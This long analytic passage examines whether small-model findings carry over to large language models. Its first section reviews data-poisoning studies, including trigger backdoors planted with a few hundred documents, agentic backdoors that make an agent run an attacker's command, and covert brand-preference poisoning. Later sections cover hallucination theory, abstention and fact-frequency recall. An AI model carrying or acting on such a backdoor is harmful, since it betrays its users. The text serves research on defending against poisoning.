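Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the compute-optimal amount of data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which produced 72 models.

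The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish. When the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down. One hundred poisoned documents were too few to cause an increase that large, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size.

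At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens, and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion. The attack still worked when the share fell by a factor of about 22, so the required share is not constant.

It is harder to tell from three doses whether the required count is exactly constant. At each size the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. If the threshold followed a power of model size, any exponent between about −0.3 and 0.3 could fit these successes and failures. The training curves narrow this range somewhat. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes began to break down after training on similar numbers of them, and the differences between sizes were within the spread between seeds.

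### Invariance or cancellation

Size and data grew together in the main runs, so the constant count could be a cancellation. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Souly and colleagues raise both possibilities. As an invented illustration, suppose the number of documents needed is

n = 150 × (r/20)^0.25,

where r is tokens per parameter. This number rises with the amount of data and falls with model size, but it is 150 for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Someone who tested only compute-optimal models would conclude that neither size nor data matters.

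The half-data and double-data runs test this by varying the clean data fourfold while model size stays fixed, from 6 to 24 billion tokens at 600 million parameters and from 20 to 80 billion at 2 billion parameters. They also allow a comparison of the two model sizes on nearly equal data, 24 billion tokens for the smaller and 20 billion for the larger. In all these runs 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, which rules out strong dilution. If the number needed were proportional to the clean data, a double-data run would need four times as many documents as a half-data run, and two thresholds that far apart can't both lie between 100 and 250.

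Weaker effects could still offset each other. Under the invented formula, the half-data runs need 126 documents and the double-data runs need 178, so 100 documents fail and 250 succeed in every case, as Souly and colleagues observed. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the large model in the earlier comparison of scales, would need 292, so 250 would not be enough. The runs from scratch can't show whether this happens in large models, because Souly and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models only at the compute-optimal ratio.

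Other experiments suggest that clean data dilutes the poison very little. Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, starting from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 updates. With the same learning rate, the model learned to switch within about four poisoned batches from each checkpoint, even though the last had already been trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

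They tested a wider range in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 80 per cent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The formula they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is now the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. It implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, whatever the target success rate. The formula puts the 80 per cent mark at 32 to 37 examples, well below what they observed, so I would trust only its weak dependence on n.

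If the amount of clean data hardly matters at a fixed model size, then model size can hardly matter either, or the number of poisoned documents needed would have changed across the compute-optimal runs, where both increased together. For simple backdoors, it therefore seems more likely that neither factor has much effect than that their effects cancel out. This inference is weakened because the widest range of clean data was tested in fine-tuning, while model sizes were compared in pretraining.

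### Documents, updates and contrast

Souly and colleagues found that the Pythia model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. They conjecture that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps, or weight updates, on poisoned data, so extra samples in the same step would be partly wasted. Even a constant count of poisoned documents may therefore be a proxy for the number of these steps.

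The main runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or the number of updates that contain them. A compute-optimal 70-million-parameter model trains for about 14,500 updates, as estimated earlier. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random among those updates, only about two pairs will land in the same one, so the two counts are nearly equal. Larger runs usually have more updates, so the conjecture predicts that they need roughly the same number of poisoned documents, but that a run with a few enormous batches needs more.

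How much a model learns from each update also depends on the learning rate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. The learning rate could therefore hide a dependence on scale, as in the earlier overwriting example. If it falls with model size, as it usually does, and the number of poisoned documents needed stays at 250, something else must compensate, perhaps faster learning in larger models.

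Clean text can also influence the effect of poisoned documents, which the simple mechanism doesn't account for. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples that shared a trigger name. On their own, these examples never made the model answer in German, the planted behaviour. After the researchers added 100,000 similar clean examples without the name, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the name appeared. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, it did so at most 4 per cent of the time.

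Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't learn to separate the trigger from the task, because it needs clean examples for contrast. Souly and colleagues included such examples in their fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired every harmful request that carried the trigger with one that didn't, and varied only the amount of unrelated data. Their result shows that unrelated data dilutes the poison very little, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples needed would stay the same without the clean requests.

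### More complex behaviour and general quality

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, limited the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". That caution was justified. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that act as agents run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 250 poisoned documents, they had no success at 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

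Hu and colleagues then put about 500,000 poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained all three sizes on it. After the full course of later training, success rates were 13, 52 and 93 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The larger models were therefore more susceptible to the same poisoned data, which is one of the two effects a cancellation requires. But they measured this after later training, so the larger models may have retained the behaviour better rather than learned it faster.

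For this behaviour, the same number of poisoned documents did not have the same effect at every model size. With a different trigger and about 25 tokens per parameter, 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent at the three sizes. Each rate came from a single run, and results in the study varied a great deal between seeds, so the peak at the middle size may be noise.

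*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) did find that a fixed number of poisoned examples stayed effective in larger datasets for another outcome, the extraction of private fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of nearly word-for-word extraction stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent in one model, and between 6.0 and 6.3 per cent in another, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. But in a third model, 50 poisoned examples worked as well as 100. If 50 are enough for the full effect, a test with 100 won't detect mild dilution by clean data.

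The count is a poor guide to how much poison harms a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched unpoisoned models. The relative increase, Δ, followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison's share of the tokens. Both C and the exponent a drifted with model size and over the course of training.

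A fractional exponent was unexpected. At the best weights for clean text, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on clean loss. If poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, the loss should therefore rise as ε², giving an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues suggest that training never finishes learning along the flattest directions of the error surface, where a little poison can move the weights a long way. Their theory gives

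a = 2β/(β + γ),

where β describes how quickly the remaining error on clean text shrinks with training time, and γ how quickly the poison's influence grows. They prove results of this kind for a simplified model, but the step to language models rests on assumptions they have yet to establish.

With a fixed number of documents, ε falls as the dataset grows. If C stayed constant, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would reduce the damage about 22-fold for a = 1 and about 100-fold for a = 1.5. In these experiments C tended to rise with model size, which would offset some of that reduction. This rise can't be attributed to parameter count alone, since the learning rate and tokens per parameter also varied with model size. Still, these results don't suggest that a fixed number of documents does constant damage. A backdoor may be different because it affects only inputs with the trigger,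 whereas general quality is an average over ordinary text.

### What later training leaves behind

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned documents meant to make models prefer one company over a competitor without a trigger. The documents imitated material that could enter a corpus through public comment sections. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, then measured how often a model favoured statements that ranked the chosen company above its competitor over the same statements with the names swapped.

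When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, this preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in base models (models before instruction tuning), with little difference between model sizes. But a fixed share gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, and the effect seems to have a ceiling at around 20 points. When the share was 0.001 per cent, the effect was well below that ceiling and grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

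A fairer test of the count is to pair models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens.

| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
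| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |

In three of the four pairs, the base models differ by less than two points despite a nine- to elevenfold difference in size. Two of those three pairs are near the ceiling, which makes them weaker evidence. The remaining pair differs by almost five points. These results give modest support for the count in base models. Size and data again grew together, so the results can't rule out that their effects cancelled.

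The match disappears after instruction tuning, which trains a base model on examples of helpful replies, and the larger model in every pair has the smaller remaining shift. At a poison share of 0.1 per cent, about 40 per cent of the original shift remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent remained at 709 million and 1.3 billion. All sizes used the same tuning recipe. If larger models learn more from each example, they may also learn more from the clean examples that displace the poison.

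Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the attack succeeding more often in larger models after later training. At 4 billion parameters, the success rate stayed between 91 and 93 per cent through three successive stages. The trigger may explain the difference, since clean tuning data that never contains it provides little training signal to change the model's response to it. Tuning aimed directly at the behaviour can be much more effective. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the German backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more of the same training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

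A developer can therefore reasonably expect a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a simple triggered behaviour in a base model of any size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, at least when the ratio of training data to parameters is near compute-optimal. Studies have not found a constant number for complex actions or for behaviours that persist after the model is trained into an assistant, and they disagree on whether larger models are more or less vulnerable.

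## Facts seen once in training and the rate of invented answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they answer a question with a plausible falsehood, such as an invented birthday. For one kind of fact, a theorem gives a minimum hallucination rate, and the formula doesn't include the model's size. Kalai and Vempala proved the original version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

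The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, which nobody could work out from one another. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur in text like its training data. When a calibrated model has to answer, its error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

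This argument from mechanism is stronger than the ones for induction heads and poisoned documents, where researchers inferred from a handful of models that size made no difference. Here premise 2 follows from the proof, which applies to any learning algorithm and so to a network of any size. Premise 3 depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the large model.

### Estimating what the training data left out

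The errors come from facts the model never saw, and the number of facts it saw once can be used to estimate how many it never saw. This method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern someone who appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of the other 9,999 mentions the same person. A new statement from the same source is much like the one removed, so it should also have about a 20 per cent chance of concerning someone absent from the training data. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

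With N statements, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ, however unevenly the source mentions different people. For N = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 the margin is about 0.06, so the missing mass almost certainly lies between 14 and 26 per cent.

Suppose we ask the model for 10,000 birthdays, drawing people from the same distribution as the training data. About 2,000 questions will concern people who do not appear in that data. If the model has to name a date, it will get five or six of these right by luck and about 1,995 wrong. Its error rate will therefore be about 20 per cent even if it correctly reproduces every birthday in its training data. These errors concern people absent from the data, so the model may well give the right birthdays for the 2,000 people who appeared once.

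### Why a calibrated model makes these errors

In Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, the model generates statements rather than answering questions. It could avoid errors by only repeating its training data, but calibration rules this out. The model is calibrated if each probability it assigns equals the average probability, under the source, of all the statements given that probability. The proof has three steps.

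1. The source gives about 20 per cent of its probability to statements outside the training data, by the Good-Turing estimate.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give such statements about 20 per cent of its own probability.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result by turning the model into a classifier. It labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). They test the classifier on an equal mix of true answers and random wrong ones, and prove that

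error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − V/K − δ.

V is the number of valid answers to a question, which is two here because "I don't know" also counts as valid. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the total the source gives to them.

The next step is where model size drops out. If a person is absent from the training data, their birthday can't have influenced the trained model. We can therefore imagine drawing the date at random after training has ended, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss on a date that nobody has drawn yet. The classification error on unseen people is a half, and doubling it gives the missing mass. With s for the share of statements whose fact appears once, the full result is

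error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with probability at least 99 per cent.

The third term allows for chance in the sample, and it is large when N is small. For 10,000 birthdays it is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although 20 per cent is still a good estimate. If s stays at 20 per cent and the model is calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent with a million statements and 19 per cent with a billion.

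Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum error rate by memorizing every fact it has seen and guessing evenly among the possible answers for the rest. A real model with poor recall would do worse, and a small one might do much worse than a large one. The theorem therefore allows error rates to fall as models grow, as long as they stay above the minimum, and a rate measured in a small model doesn't predict the rate in a large one.

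The minimum can also change with the amount of training data. Larger models usually train on more text, and the share of facts that appear once, s, may change as the text grows. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, this share stays constant however large the collection grows. They also note that developers remove duplicates from training text, which would raise the share. A researcher who measures s in a small dataset and applies it to a large one is therefore assuming, without saying so, that s doesn't change with scale.

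### Which assumptions could fail

Calibration is the assumption most closely tied to how developers train models. A base model learns by minimizing its loss on the training text. If it gives too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a constant slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that constant, so training should push δ towards zero. They limit this argument to models "powerful enough" to make the adjustment. Size could therefore matter, but a single multiplier is a simple adjustment, so the exception probably concerns only very small or barely trained networks.

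Later training is a more serious threat to calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers.

A fact may be arbitrary because it follows no pattern, or effectively arbitrary for a particular model because that model can't detect the pattern. Kalai and Vempala give the example of lunch. Most lunches are unpredictable, but some people eat the same thing in the same place every day, and a model that learned their habits would hallucinate less. Larger models may detect weaker patterns than small ones do, so facts that are effectively arbitrary for a small model could be partly predictable for a large one. Later training can't make birthdays predictable, but a model that learns to look them up in a database no longer has to guess.

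The original theorem also gave the model no way to abstain. The 2025 version allows it, but a calibrated model abstains only as often as abstentions appear in its training text. People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write that they don't know it, so a base model will mostly guess. Later training can change this directly by rewarding the model for abstaining. Size could also have an effect if larger models are better at detecting which questions they can't answer correctly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

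Both versions assume that the training text is free of errors. Errors would probably make hallucinations more common. The 2025 version also assumes that the questions put to the model follow the same distribution as those in its training data. A different mix could raise or lower the rate. For example, people who ask mostly about celebrities will rarely ask about anyone the model hasn't seen.

### Tests with a controlled share of once-seen facts

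In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the relationship in bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements that listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 statements of its own. The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data by drawing the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large.

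As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent, half of what the share alone would suggest. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the share, because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to which quantities should move together and did not check it strictly.

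They then changed the models' calibration while keeping the share of once-seen facts fixed. Giving extra weight to 312 training statements, about 6 per cent of the data, made the models overconfident about those statements and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the theorem, under which a less calibrated model can make fewer errors.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on 10,000 invented biographies: T5-Small (about 60 million parameters), T5-Large (about 770 million), GPT2-Medium (about 350 million) and GPT2-Large (about 770 million). They varied the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent, and all four models hallucinated less when that share was lower. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40 per cent but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The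 GPT-2 models improved by 8 to 10 per cent when the repetition came at the start instead. The best timing therefore depended on the architecture and was the same for both sizes of each.

This is some evidence that the direction of the relationship holds across sizes, though two models per architecture is a small sample. But when Miao and Kearns tried to estimate how much the hallucination rate changes with the share of once-seen facts and with miscalibration, the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data. A researcher could therefore use a small model to learn that repeating facts reduces hallucination, but not to learn how large the reduction would be in a large model.

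Comparisons of finished models cover more sizes but don't control the training data. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested how models respond to programming requests that they can't fulfil. When the task was theoretically impossible, the hallucination rate fell from 0.84 in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 0.32 in the largest group. When the request relied on a plausible but nonexistent component, such as an invented software package, the rate fell less, from 0.88 to 0.61, and the correlation with size was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, since a model can learn the rules of computation but has no rule for telling which plausible package names are real. But nobody counted how often the relevant facts appeared in training, and one model with 428 billion parameters had a rate of 0.31 on invented components, much better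 than the rest.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a larger difference. One of its measures, which reflects whether a model recognizes the person or thing it is asked about, fell from 54.75 per cent in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91 per cent in larger commercial models. The commercial models probably also had more training data and more extensive later training, so the drop can't be attributed to parameter count.

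### Guessing and abstaining in current models

The hallucination rates that developers now quote often come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered. Artificial Analysis published the following rates in October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

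| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The theorem concerns the share of *all* answers that are wrong, while these figures give the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest would have a hallucination rate of 50 per cent on this test, and would give wrong answers to 10 per cent of all questions. A model that answers only 10 per cent correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest would have a hallucination rate of 10 per cent, but would still give wrong answers to 9 per cent of all questions. The test also uses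 difficult questions instead of a sample from the training text, and the models have all been through later training.

How often a model abstains can greatly change its hallucination rate, even if the facts it has learned stay the same. In the birthday example, the model that always guessed gave about 1,995 wrong answers to 10,000 questions, a hallucination rate of 100 per cent by Artificial Analysis's definition. Suppose later training makes it answer "I don't know" for 90 per cent of the people it hasn't seen. It now gives about 200 wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 10 per cent, although the share of once-seen facts is still 20 per cent.

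The theorem still holds, because the model is no longer calibrated to its training text. That text always gave a date, whereas the model now outputs "I don't know" for 18 per cent of all questions. δ is therefore 0.18, which lowers the minimum error rate from about 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. The model's actual error rate is also about 2 per cent.

Gemini 4 Carbon is a real example from the table. Its rate was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, though the parameter count and training data were the same at both settings. Small models can have low rates too, because a model that knows very little can still score well on this measure by declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, had one of the three lowest rates on the test, at 8 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B, with one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, on an earlier version of the Artificial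 Analysis leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right was better than abstaining. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A threshold of 90 per cent would then carry a penalty of nine points. AA-Omniscience's main score already works somewhat like this. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence.

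### Objections to the theorem's relevance

The most common objection is that people don't use base models. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They reply that the theorem explains where hallucinations come from, while the incentives in later training and testing explain why they persist. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as an explanation, but in making it they concede that later training can override the mechanism. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for a finished model unless someone also measures how far that model has moved from calibration.

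Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. In their setting, the only way to avoid it is to stop making new statements. That is a severe restriction, though it may be acceptable for birthdays, where a new statement is almost always a wrong guess.

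It would be far less acceptable in science, where the aim is to make new statements. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because true statements are so rare that a model would then have almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one false statement for each discovery.

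Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families on datasets with different shares of once-seen facts, then asked the models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. A higher share of once-seen facts consistently led to *more* discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

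Their theory also shows how model size could matter again. The minimum rate of discovery depends on how much of a model's new output falls outside the frontier, among statements that are almost certainly false, and this is a property of the model, not the data. If larger models are better at staying within the frontier, a large and a small model trained on the same data could produce the same number of new statements but different numbers of false ones.

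*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) connects errors more directly to model size. It considers an ideal case in which the model has seen every fact, the data contain no errors and the model may reject any statement it doesn't recognize. The missing mass is zero, so the singleton theorem gives no reason to expect errors. But the model has limited memory, and Guo and Li prove that the most efficient way to use that memory is to recognize every true statement but confidently accept some false ones.

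A model that accepts every true statement and a fraction ε of false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 6.6 bits if it accepts one false statement in a hundred, and about 10 if it accepts one in a thousand. For a billion facts, the lower rate requires an extra 3.3 billion bits. Guo and Li add that the memory available for arbitrary facts may be much smaller than one would estimate from the parameter count, because the parameters also store grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge.

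Kalai and Vempala's theorem is compatible with this result, since it sets only a minimum error rate, and other causes can add to it. They had suggested limited capacity as a reason why models invent references to books and articles, most of which appear in the training data more than once. For facts like these, the share seen once is a poor guide to the error rate, and a larger model may well make fewer mistakes.

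## Fact frequency and recall in models of different sizes

Models fail to recall many of the facts that people ask about, even though most of these facts appear more than once in the training text. The usual explanation is that the facts do not appear often enough. Each mention of Dante alongside Florence strengthens the association between the two names, and after enough mentions the model can give Florence as Dante's birthplace. This explanation does not involve parameter count, so a researcher might measure how recall depends on frequency in a small model and expect the same relationship in a large one.

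Researchers have found that models of many sizes recall frequently mentioned facts more easily than rare ones. But the number of mentions needed for reliable recall seems to fall as models grow, so a frequency threshold measured in a small model is a poor guide to the threshold in a large one.

### Counting relevant documents

The best-known early evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question in two large sets of factual questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The count is approximate. They read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

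The study covered several model families, including BLOOM, whose models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 were. The GPT-Neo family, trained on a different corpus, showed a similar trend.

Rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues ran a causal test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, which both models mostly got wrong. The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer updates, but this explains at most a small part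 of the decline. The result is good evidence that frequency affects recall, at least in a model of that size.

The same study gave reasons to doubt that frequency was enough. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. The line covered about two and a half orders of magnitude in size and the estimate extends it by almost seven more, so the estimate is more useful as a sign of how slowly accuracy rose than as a forecast.

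### A correlation missing from small models

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the trivia test on the Pythia models. They also tested simple arithmetic, comparing accuracy on each number with how often that number had appeared in training so far. A correlation between frequency and accuracy emerged in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but only after 65,000 updates, about 45 per cent of the way through training, and was largely absent from smaller models. Biderman and colleagues described this correlation as an emergent property of larger models.

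Models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely answered any of the questions in this test correctly, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. When accuracy is close to zero, it has little room to vary with frequency or anything else. Because of this floor effect, a researcher who could afford only a 410-million-parameter model might have wrongly concluded that frequency has no effect on recall.

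Suppose a tenfold increase in frequency doubles the odds of a correct answer in every model, and an experimenter asks 500 questions about rare facts and 500 about facts ten times as common. A large model that gets half the rare questions right will score 250 on those and about 333 on the common ones. A small model that gets 1 per cent of the rare questions right will score 5 and about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Frequency has the same effect on the odds in both models, but the experimenter would detect it only in the large one.

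A small model can still show the effect if the test is easier. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models and tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Because the facts were invented, the number of exposures was known exactly, whereas a count based on names includes documents that mention both names without stating the fact. The models and facts differed from those in the Pythia study, but the result makes it likely that Pythia's small models showed no frequency effect because the questions were too hard for them.

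Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, more often gave the true, memorized capital. This shift began with the countries mentioned most often in training and spread to rarer ones. It could reflect stronger memory or a weaker tendency to copy from the prompt, since either would change the answers for well-known countries first.

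Very common facts can hide the effect of size in a similar way. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner et al., 2025) compared models of several sizes and architectures trained on the same data. Most performed similarly on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. A proxy model could therefore look like a good substitute for a larger model if the test contained only frequent facts.

### A formula with both size and frequency

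Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. They could not inspect the training data, so they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. The counts ranged from about 8.6 million for energy to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

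An automated service compared each reference with published records, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded the service, which is a conflict of interest, but the other four carried out the comparison with human judgements. The service agreed with people in 94 per cent of cases, and every disagreement involved a real paper that the service had failed to confirm.

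The main analysis used 16 dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. They came from four families and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60 per cent of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explained 42 per cent, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points.

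Smith and colleagues also report that the explained variance rises to between 74 and 94 per cent within individual families. Those figures aren't comparable with the 60 per cent, because they come from straight-line fits of each model's *average* score against size alone, and averaging over topics removes the variation that frequency is supposed to explain. Each family also has only three to six models. The equivalent figure for all 16 models together is 79 per cent, so separating the families improves the fit much less than a comparison with the 60 per cent would imply.

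The formula gives the following scores for three model sizes and three levels of topic frequency.

| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1 million works | Gap between rarest and commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Frequency has the same coefficient in every row, but the gap is about six times as large at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion. A constant frequency effect can therefore appear to emerge as models get larger, as it did in the Pythia study.

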